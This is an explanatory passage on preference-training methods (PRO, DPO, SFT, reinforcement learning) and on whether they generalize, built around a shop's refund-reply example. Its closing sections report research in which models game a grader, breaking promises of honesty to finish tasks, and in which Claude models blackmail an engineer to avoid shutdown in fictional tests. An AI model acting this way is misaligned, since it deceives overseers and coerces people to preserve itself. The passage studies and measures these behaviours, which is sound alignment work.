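The first part is a Plackett-Luce loss, and the second is SFT on the best answer, with weight $\lambda$.

Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on long answers, but it also shrinks the differences between the answers' scores. Suppose two replies have 30 tokens each, with a probability of 0.7 per token in one and 0.6 in the other. The model is about 100 times as likely to write the first, yet PRO's averaged scores give it only a 54% chance of ranking above the second. To widen the differences, PRO multiplies the scores by the gap between a reward model's ratings of the answers. Large gaps then count for more than near-ties, so the model doesn't learn to avoid a reply that was almost as good as the best.

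The supervised fine-tuning part was necessary for readable text. With two candidate answers, removing it cut the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers on a 100-point scale, from 21.5 to 9.9, although the reward fell only from 55.35 to 53.25.

Marking one answer as best and leaving the rest unordered takes less work than collecting a full ranking. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *STAIF* for requirements that no program can check, such as an encouraging tone. They take an instruction, delete or reverse one of these requirements, and have a language model answer the altered version, which produces a reply that is wrong in a known way. The shop could produce hundreds of curt replies this way by removing "be kind" from its prompt. The training loss contains only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula, which is the probability that the best answer ranks above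 all the others. Hong and colleagues handle requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, in a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

### How much the order below first place adds

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which has two candidate answers per prompt. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the results out of 100. The model scored 38.94 before this training, 48.83 after SFT on the preferred answers, 52.75 after DPO and 55.35 after PRO. In this experiment, DPO and PRO, which also use the rejected answer, clearly beat SFT. But RLHF scored only 48.93, barely more than SFT, which suggests that the team didn't get the best possible results from every baseline.

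They then added a third answer to each prompt, written by either Alpaca (a small open model) or ChatGPT, and used a reward model to rank the three. The results table for this setting includes a strong baseline called "BoN". The name usually means best-of-N sampling, but here it means SFT on whichever answer the reward model scored highest.

That baseline got 57.66 with the Alpaca answers and 63.83 with the ChatGPT ones. PRO got 58.72 and 67.97, and in the Alpaca case DPO beat both with 59.27. Choosing better targets therefore raised plain SFT by 9 to 15 points, and PRO's ranking loss added 1 to 4 more. Much of what looks like a benefit of ranking can come from knowing which answer is best and training on it. (Someone, or some reward model, still had to compare the answers to find that out.)

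*Soft Preference Optimization* reports a cleaner test. It used about 5,000 prompts with four children's stories each, all written by a 110-million-parameter model trained on the TinyStories dataset. GPT-4o ranked the four stories by how coherent and engaging they would be for older students. The baseline was trained with SFT on the top-ranked story for each prompt. When trained on the full rankings, the ranking version of DPO won 67.0% of comparisons against this baseline, and the paper's own method won 68.5%. S-DPO, another ranking method, won only 55.1%.

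Both projects also tried an intermediate version that keeps the best answer and treats the others as unordered losers:

| Test | SFT on the best | Best against the rest | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, third answer from Alpaca (reward) | 57.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Song and colleagues, third answer from ChatGPT (reward) | 63.8 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| *Soft Preference Optimization*, TinyStories (win rate) | 50.0 | 70.5 | 68.5 |

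Including the lower-ranked responses in training helps, at least in the last two rows, but keeping their order adds little. On TinyStories, discarding the order gave the better result, although that version also gained from a weighting scheme that didn't help with full rankings. Without the weighting, its win rate was 67.8%.

This counts against the two-model example, where all of the difference came from the order of B, C and D. The order could still matter for the shop, because an average reward or win rate can hide a rare and costly mistake such as a wrongful refund. The middle column also suggests that it may be more useful to start by collecting several bad replies marked as bad than by carefully ordering them.

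The bad replies can be poorly written. Song and colleagues found that, with four candidates, adding one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They suggest that varied bad examples show the model more of what to avoid.

All of these models are small and old, and other models did most of the judging. When Song and colleagues asked people to compare PRO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, PRO won 22.5% of the time, lost 21.25% and tied on the rest. The human judges didn't compare PRO with SFT.

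### Tests on newer models and with other judges

*Soft Preference Optimization* also includes a test on Llama 2 7B with pairs of answers. Against an SFT model, DPO won 59.2% of comparisons and the paper's method won 61.6%. Correcting for answer length lowered these figures to 51.3% and 56.3%, so most of DPO's lead came from longer answers, which judges tend to reward. A shop that already gets too many replies like B could make the problem worse by training on preferences like these, unless its own staff had marked the long replies down.

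In a 2026 paper on unreliable rankings, Wu and colleagues compared training losses based on pairs of answers with losses based on whole rankings on two Qwen3 models, with four answers per prompt. They measured how well the trained model's scores for new answers matched the recorded order, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On the model with 8 billion weights, the ranking loss reached 0.362 and pairwise DPO 0.316, which means about 68% and 66% of pairs were in the right order. On the model with 0.6 billion weights, the ranking loss did slightly worse than DPO, at 0.288 against 0.298.

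The larger model also kept its advantage when the team swapped the two closest answers in every training ranking. When they moved a worse answer to first place in every ranking, both methods fell close to zero. Ranking the wrong answer first does much more harm than misordering near-ties, because the top answer appears in the first and largest contrast.

Those results are scores for existing answers. In a second experiment, the model generated its own candidates during training and a reward model ranked them. Training on rankings of four candidates brought no reliable benefit over training on pairs. Before this training, GPT-4 chose the 8-billion-weight model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 24.6% of the time. That figure was 25.0% after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on rankings of four. A correction for noisy rankings raised the figures to 27.7% for pairs and 28.9%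 for rankings of four.

In the same runs, the reward model scored the trained models above the SFT starting point 65% to 72% of the time. These gains are larger than those an outside judge found, but the outside judge's results are the better guide because the models were trained on the reward model's scores.

### Models trained on comparisons still misorder answers

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the probabilities of models trained on comparisons mostly didn't reflect the order of the answers. If the training had taught the models that order, their probabilities should have reflected it.

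The researchers first fine-tuned several models on preferred answers alone. Ranking accuracy barely rose, which didn't surprise them because this training contains nothing about the relative quality of the two answers. This first result supports the argument against SFT. They then looked at public models that developers had trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The table gives these models' ranking accuracy on two sets of human comparisons, with each log-probability divided by the length of the answer. The starting point is a base model for Llama 2 and Gemma, and an SFT model for the other two.

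| Model (7 billion weights) | Anthropic data, before | After | AlpacaFarm data, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.1% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma | 51.9% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| Tülu 2 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr | 49.5% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 54.3% |

All of these figures are close to chance, and without the correction for length they fall below 50%. On a dataset with four ranked answers per prompt, the models got the complete order right 1% to 4% of the time, compared with 4% for random ordering. The one exception was a synthetic dataset on which several models exceeded 90%, but base models did about as well there, so preference training doesn't explain the high scores.

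Part of the explanation is in the DPO derivation. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, Chen and colleagues show that perfect training would give

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model favours the worse answer 100 to 1, and 60% of raters prefer the better one. The raters' odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the correction is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the final ratio of better to worse is 0.58 and the worse answer is still more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the correction is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, so the ratio is about 33 and the better answer becomes more likely.

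Odds of 100 to 1 are not unusual for whole answers. As in the PRO example, a small difference per token can produce them over 30 tokens, and a difference in length can produce odds of billions to one. But the correction grows quickly with the strength of the preference, and if 90% of raters agree, it is a factor of about 3.5 billion at $\beta$ = 0.1. The pairs that stay wrong after perfect training are therefore mostly ones on which raters nearly split, and a shop would lose little by getting those wrong.

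So the formula can't explain accuracies near 50%. Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm data, where several people judged each pair, to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would achieve for a range of values of $\beta$. The median was at least 97% for three of the four models and 73% for Gemma, well above the accuracy of real training.

Researchers trained three models with DPO on the Anthropic data. They report that when Pythia 2.8B's loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had wrong at the start. Training had mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

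The loss on a pair of answers can fall a good deal while the model still favours the worse one. Chen and colleagues proved that the order is correct only once the loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the logarithm of the starting odds in favour of the worse answer. For starting odds of 100 to 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.49. If it stops at 0.55, training has improved the odds 22-fold, but the model still favours the worse answer by 4.5 to 1.

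### Why the win rate can rise all the same

That 22-fold improvement doesn't change ranking accuracy, but a customer would notice it. Suppose a model writes only A or D and is initially 100 times as likely to write D, so it writes A about 1% of the time. After the improvement, it writes A 18% of the time. If a judge prefers A to D with probability 8/9 and counts identical replies as half a win, the new model beats the old one 57% of the time, even though both have a ranking accuracy of zero.

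Ranking accuracy is also based on the probabilities of exact wordings, while readers respond to what a reply says. Suppose a model can phrase a kind refusal in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.08%, and a wrongful refund in 20 ways, each with a probability of 1%. It refuses kindly 80% of the time, yet every kind refusal is less probable than every wrongful refund, so any recorded pair would count as an error. DPO could have raised the probabilities of all 1,000 kind refusals together, including ones absent from the training data, without improving ranking accuracy.

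The low accuracies are therefore weak evidence that preference training fails to improve behaviour. They are better evidence against a common explanation of how it works, which is that the model learns to give preferred answers higher probabilities than rejected ones. SFT and DPO both fail by that standard, so the case for DPO has to rest on what the models write.

Chen and colleagues studied models of at most 7 billion weights, and their training runs used one dataset. They suggest that it would likely help to start from a better model or to keep collecting comparisons between the current model's own answers. Such answers tend to start with less extreme odds. If the model favours the worse of two answers by 3 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the same 60% majority and the same $\beta$ of 0.1 give a final ratio of 19 to 1 in favour of the better one. This gives the shop a reason to have staff compare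 replies from its own model rather than replies written by hand or taken from elsewhere.

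## Testing whether the steering carries over to new cases

Suppose one of these methods gets the shop's model to answer the jacket letter with something like A nine times out of ten. Next week's letters will be about boots, birthday presents and a lost parcel. The shop can test whether the model has learned the preference or only the right reply to one letter by changing one thing at a time. These tests run roughly from easiest to hardest.

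| What is new | The shop's test | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 late-refund letters that played no part in writing the prompt or training the model, plus some from before day 30 | The model has learned more than one reply, and more than "always refuse" |
| Wordings | 50 letters, each in five versions, such as "six weeks ago" for "45 days" | The decision depends on the facts and not on the phrasing |
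| Combinations of requirements | Letters about a refund, a repair and a late delivery, after training on each separately | The model can balance rules that it has only met one at a time |
| Candidate answers | Replies that staff never compared, such as A followed by "but I've made an exception for you" | The model has learned what is wrong with D, not just what D looks like |
| Users | The second shop's order, A, C, B, D, in place of A, B, C, D | The model follows the preference it receives and not an average one |
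| Domains | Employees who ask for leave after the deadline | The preference for a kind, brief and correct refusal isn't tied to refunds |

The shop should also run each test without the steering. A chat model may already refuse late refunds politely, in which case a pass is not evidence that the shop's prompt or training worked.

The first test needs so many letters because wrongful refunds are rare. If the model makes no such mistake in 100 letters, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, since a model with that rate would make no mistakes in 100 letters about 5% of the time. After 300 letters without a mistake, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1% for the error rate.

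Average accuracy across reworded letters can hide how often rewording changes the model's decision. A model that gets 48 of 50 letters right in each of the five versions may be failing on the same two letters every time, or on ten different ones. A better measure is the number of letters on which any rewording changes the decision.

The reply that makes an exception opens exactly like A, so training on "A is better than D" may never have made this reply less likely. If the shop can see the model's probabilities, it can check where this reply ranks. Otherwise, it has to search the model's output for exceptions.

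Earlier experiments cover parts of this list. The reward models that mostly ignored swapped labels would do badly with the second shop. Chang and colleagues' model, which was trained to change one quality of a text at a time, showed no clear gain in control when asked to change two. FLAN and T0 did well on held-out kinds of task, but most of those tasks had one correct answer. The order of difficulty is approximate, since a model can handle a new domain but fail on a new separator.

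### Training under one rule and testing under another

Policies also change. If the shop extends its refund window to 60 days and edits the number in the prompt, the model should now approve a refund requested on day 45. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a request mentions "day 45" will get this wrong.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran this kind of test on a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion weights that can read images. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, the model could make 24 with 3 × 10 − 4 − 2 in training and 13 + 3 + 2 × 4 in the test.

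The other task was navigating a city. The model trained on compass directions such as "north", and the test allowed only relative ones such as "left". Some versions of the tasks kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw. The model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in other cities.

The team first trained every model with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the answers. The table gives scores under the new conditions. The card rows count solved games, and the direction rows count correct steps.

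| Change between training and test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped and SFT did harm in every row. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is good evidence that a trained habit can override a written instruction, which is what the shop has to worry about. It is weaker evidence that the model lost the ability to navigate, because a model that keeps writing "north" where only "left" and "right" count will score close to zero however well it can navigate.

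Reinforcement learning produced only small gains in the card game when the card values changed, and the model still failed 85% of the text games. Its success also depended on being able to revise each answer after a checking program commented on it. Under the new card values, reinforcement learning added 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.48 points with one.

Reinforcement learning failed too in every card game run without the initial SFT, because the base model's responses rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. It also failed when it started from a model with far too much SFT, because it could not undo that model's overfitting to the training rule.

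### When supervised fine-tuning does carry over

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues argued that such failures come partly from how researchers had used SFT. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning by a larger model, keeping only solutions with a correct final answer. They then tested the models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, open-ended answers and safety.

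Over eight passes through the data, several of Qwen3-14B's scores outside mathematics fell and then rose above the base model's. A team that stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT doesn't carry over, because the model was by then much better at mathematics but had gained little on some other reasoning tests, and its scores for following instructions and for open-ended answers had fallen. Its answers became very long while the scores were down, as it kept pursuing unproductive lines of reasoning, and shortened again as the scores recovered.

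Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on 2,500 problems eight times scored 61.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while one trained on 20,000 problems once scored 48.0%. Clear signs of overtraining appeared mainly when the team doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and held it constant for 16 passes.

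The team also compared several kinds of training data. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | AIME | Code | Science | Following instructions | Open-ended quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
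| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

Training on poor data made the model worse at almost everything, including mathematics. It became better at mathematics, coding and science after training on good data from a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains almost no knowledge of those subjects, so the model had probably learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

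Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B's score on code rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%, and InternLM2.5-20B became worse at following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B barely improved on anything and got worse on some tests. It kept writing long answers without solving more problems, which suggests that it had copied little beyond the style of the reasoning.

All three main models also complied with harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning. The increase was much smaller after training on the same data with the reasoning removed. The models' answers tended to include justifications for complying, such as "for educational purposes". A rule-based detector found such justifications in 67.3% of answers after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training.

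The last column of the table matters most for the shop because it comes closest to measuring a preference among acceptable answers. A reward model scored open-ended replies, and training without long reasoning scored 2.11, compared with 1.42 for training with it. The other two models showed the same pattern. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.69 between two replies means that the higher-scoring one is preferred about two times in three. The scores come from only one reward model, but they suggest that data that makes a model better at solving problems does not necessarily make its replies more welcome.

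### What reconciles the two papers

Chu and colleagues trained an older model without long written reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues got their best results with checked solutions, long reasoning, repeated passes and a strong base model, and the benefits shrank or disappeared when one of these was missing. Narrow training data can't fully explain the earlier failure, because the number game in the later paper closely resembles the card game.

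The tests also differed: Chu and colleagues changed a rule, so a habit from training led to wrong answers, whereas in the later paper a habit such as checking one's work was useful in every new subject. SFT could therefore carry a skill from mathematics to code and still leave a model unable to stop applying the 30-day rule. The later paper's main experiments don't change a rule, so they can't show whether long reasoning would have prevented SFT's failure in the card game.

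Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on other tests were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to reward design.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference to data. It filters SFT examples to try to close the gap in models that handle images and text.

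Neither Chu and colleagues nor Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on ranked answers, and nearly all their tests have answers that a program can check. Such a program would mark A, B and C as correct. The papers help the shop predict whether a model will apply a changed refund rule, but not whether a model that prefers B to C for refunds will do the same for repairs.

### Why reinforcement learning might have an advantage

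One long-standing explanation is that errors build up. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, SFT trains a model on other people's answers, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this explains much, because a language model normally can't take back a token it has written. The explanation fits the card game better, since that model could revise its answers and gained more when it had more chances to.

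Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning first trains a separate reward model on the preference data, but this step can't add information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same language model if training is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent exactly the same preferences.

In practice, adding a reward model helped. Researchers trained Pythia models to summarize posts in two ways, both using the DPO loss. In the first, the model learned directly from the original human comparisons. In the second, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and the worst. The second method's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher, even though it used no extra human judgements.

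The preferred explanation is that judging a reply is often easier than writing one. It takes one check to notice that a reply gives away money, but answering a complaint about three things takes dozens of good word choices in a row. A reward model can learn to judge replies from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for models whose replies score well under this fairly simple reward model.

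This theory predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as easy as judging. Training on the model's own summaries then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They scored summaries by their word overlap with a human reference. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The advantage disappeared here too.

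The same paper gives evidence against some rival explanations. Nearly tripling the training data with new posts hardly helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from more training alone. However, the two-word test replaced human judgements with GPT-4o's, and all the experiments concern summaries. The experiments explain why a model might do better on new letters of a familiar kind, but they don't test new rules or new users.

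A different explanation concerns how far training moves a model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for an old distribution $p$ and a new one $q$ is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The rambling model from the last section writes A, B, C and D 10%, 50%, 20% and 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrongful refund, the closest model that always earns the reward drops D and keeps A, B and C in their old proportions, at 12.5%, 62.5% and 25%. Its divergence from the starting model is log 1.25, or 0.22. A model that writes only A also always earns the reward, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

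The paper proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the successful model closest to the original, while the result of SFT depends on its target answers. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods could teach the model new tasks in mathematics, science and software tool use. SFT weakened the model's older skills, but reinforcement learning left them nearly intact.

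A version of this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot in a small test on images of digits, and 71% in the language models. The SFT loss itself didn't seem to cause the forgetting, since in the digit test, models trained with SFT on labels chosen to keep them as close as possible to their starting point forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning.

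Training on the model's own answers was what preserved its old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that used only the model's correct answers, and it preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model did about as badly as SFT. The shop could use the first method without a reward model. Its model would draft several replies to each letter, staff would pick the good ones, and the shop would train on those with the ordinary SFT loss, then repeat with the updated model.

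Staying close to the starting point also preserves bad habits. In the example, B, the rambling reply, rose from 50% to 62.5% because it was scored as a complete success. If the shop wants shorter replies, its staff have to give B a lower score. These experiments also didn't test whether a model applies a new preference to new cases, which is different from keeping old skills.

In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for five tasks and then merged them in pairs by combining their weights. Averaged over the tasks, performance dropped by 18% to 22% for models trained with supervised fine-tuning and by 7% to 17% for models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's smaller drop to training on the model's own answers, to updates that shrink as the model succeeds, and to learning from good and bad answers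 together.

The results on bad answers may disagree because some measure what survives a merge and others measure how well a model remembers old tasks. The results also varied a lot between tasks. With one merging method, the SFT model lost a quarter of its score for following instructions, while the other model lost nothing. On a task of ranking pairs, both models lost only a few percent, so the other model's advantage may be small for the skill closest to judging replies.

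### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can fail in its own way because it rewards replies that suit the grader, the person or program that scores them, while the shop wants replies that suit its customers. If the same replies always suit both during training, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that has learned what the shop wants. The two models differ only in cases where the grader and the customers would prefer different replies.

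In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which a grader and OpenAI leaders had different preferences. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

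The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
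|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This motive sometimes appeared explicitly in the late version's written reasoning. Across 14 coding tests involving harmless style differences, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

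The team tested the method on models it had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the target each time. However, the beliefs were artificial, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would have, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often a released model breaks promises.

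The habit of guessing what a grader will score highly carries over very well to new cases, because it works in almost any setting with a grader. The tests at the start of this section are therefore unlikely to reveal it if the shop scores them with the same reward model it used in training. Staff should judge at least some of the new letters without seeing the reward model's scores. If those scores keep rising while the staff's ratings stay flat, the model is probably learning to get high scores rather than to write the letters the shop wants.

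### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

Developers face the same carry-over problem when they try to give a model good values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. The tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

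The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced dilemmas similar to those in the tests and always resisted temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

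Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which cover other situations. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

The team also tried a less direct approach, writing conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant faces no temptation itself and has no tools to act with. Three million tokens of this data did as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of dilemmas with reasons. The resulting model also had the best overall score for behaviour in an older version of the audits.

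Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of careful editing, because a model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely better than before training.

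Most of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, so the choice between it and reinforcement learning can't explain why training carried over with one dataset and not with another. The shop could try something similar by adding conversations in which the assistant explains to a new employee why late refunds get a kind, short refusal. Values such as honesty are much broader than a preference for A over B, so the benefit there is a guess.

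The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents about different sets of values, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models generalized to different values. The two shops also showed a model the same good replies for different reasons, but here the earlier documents helped determine which reasons the model learned from the examples.

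Even so, changes in a model's character don't always carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas.
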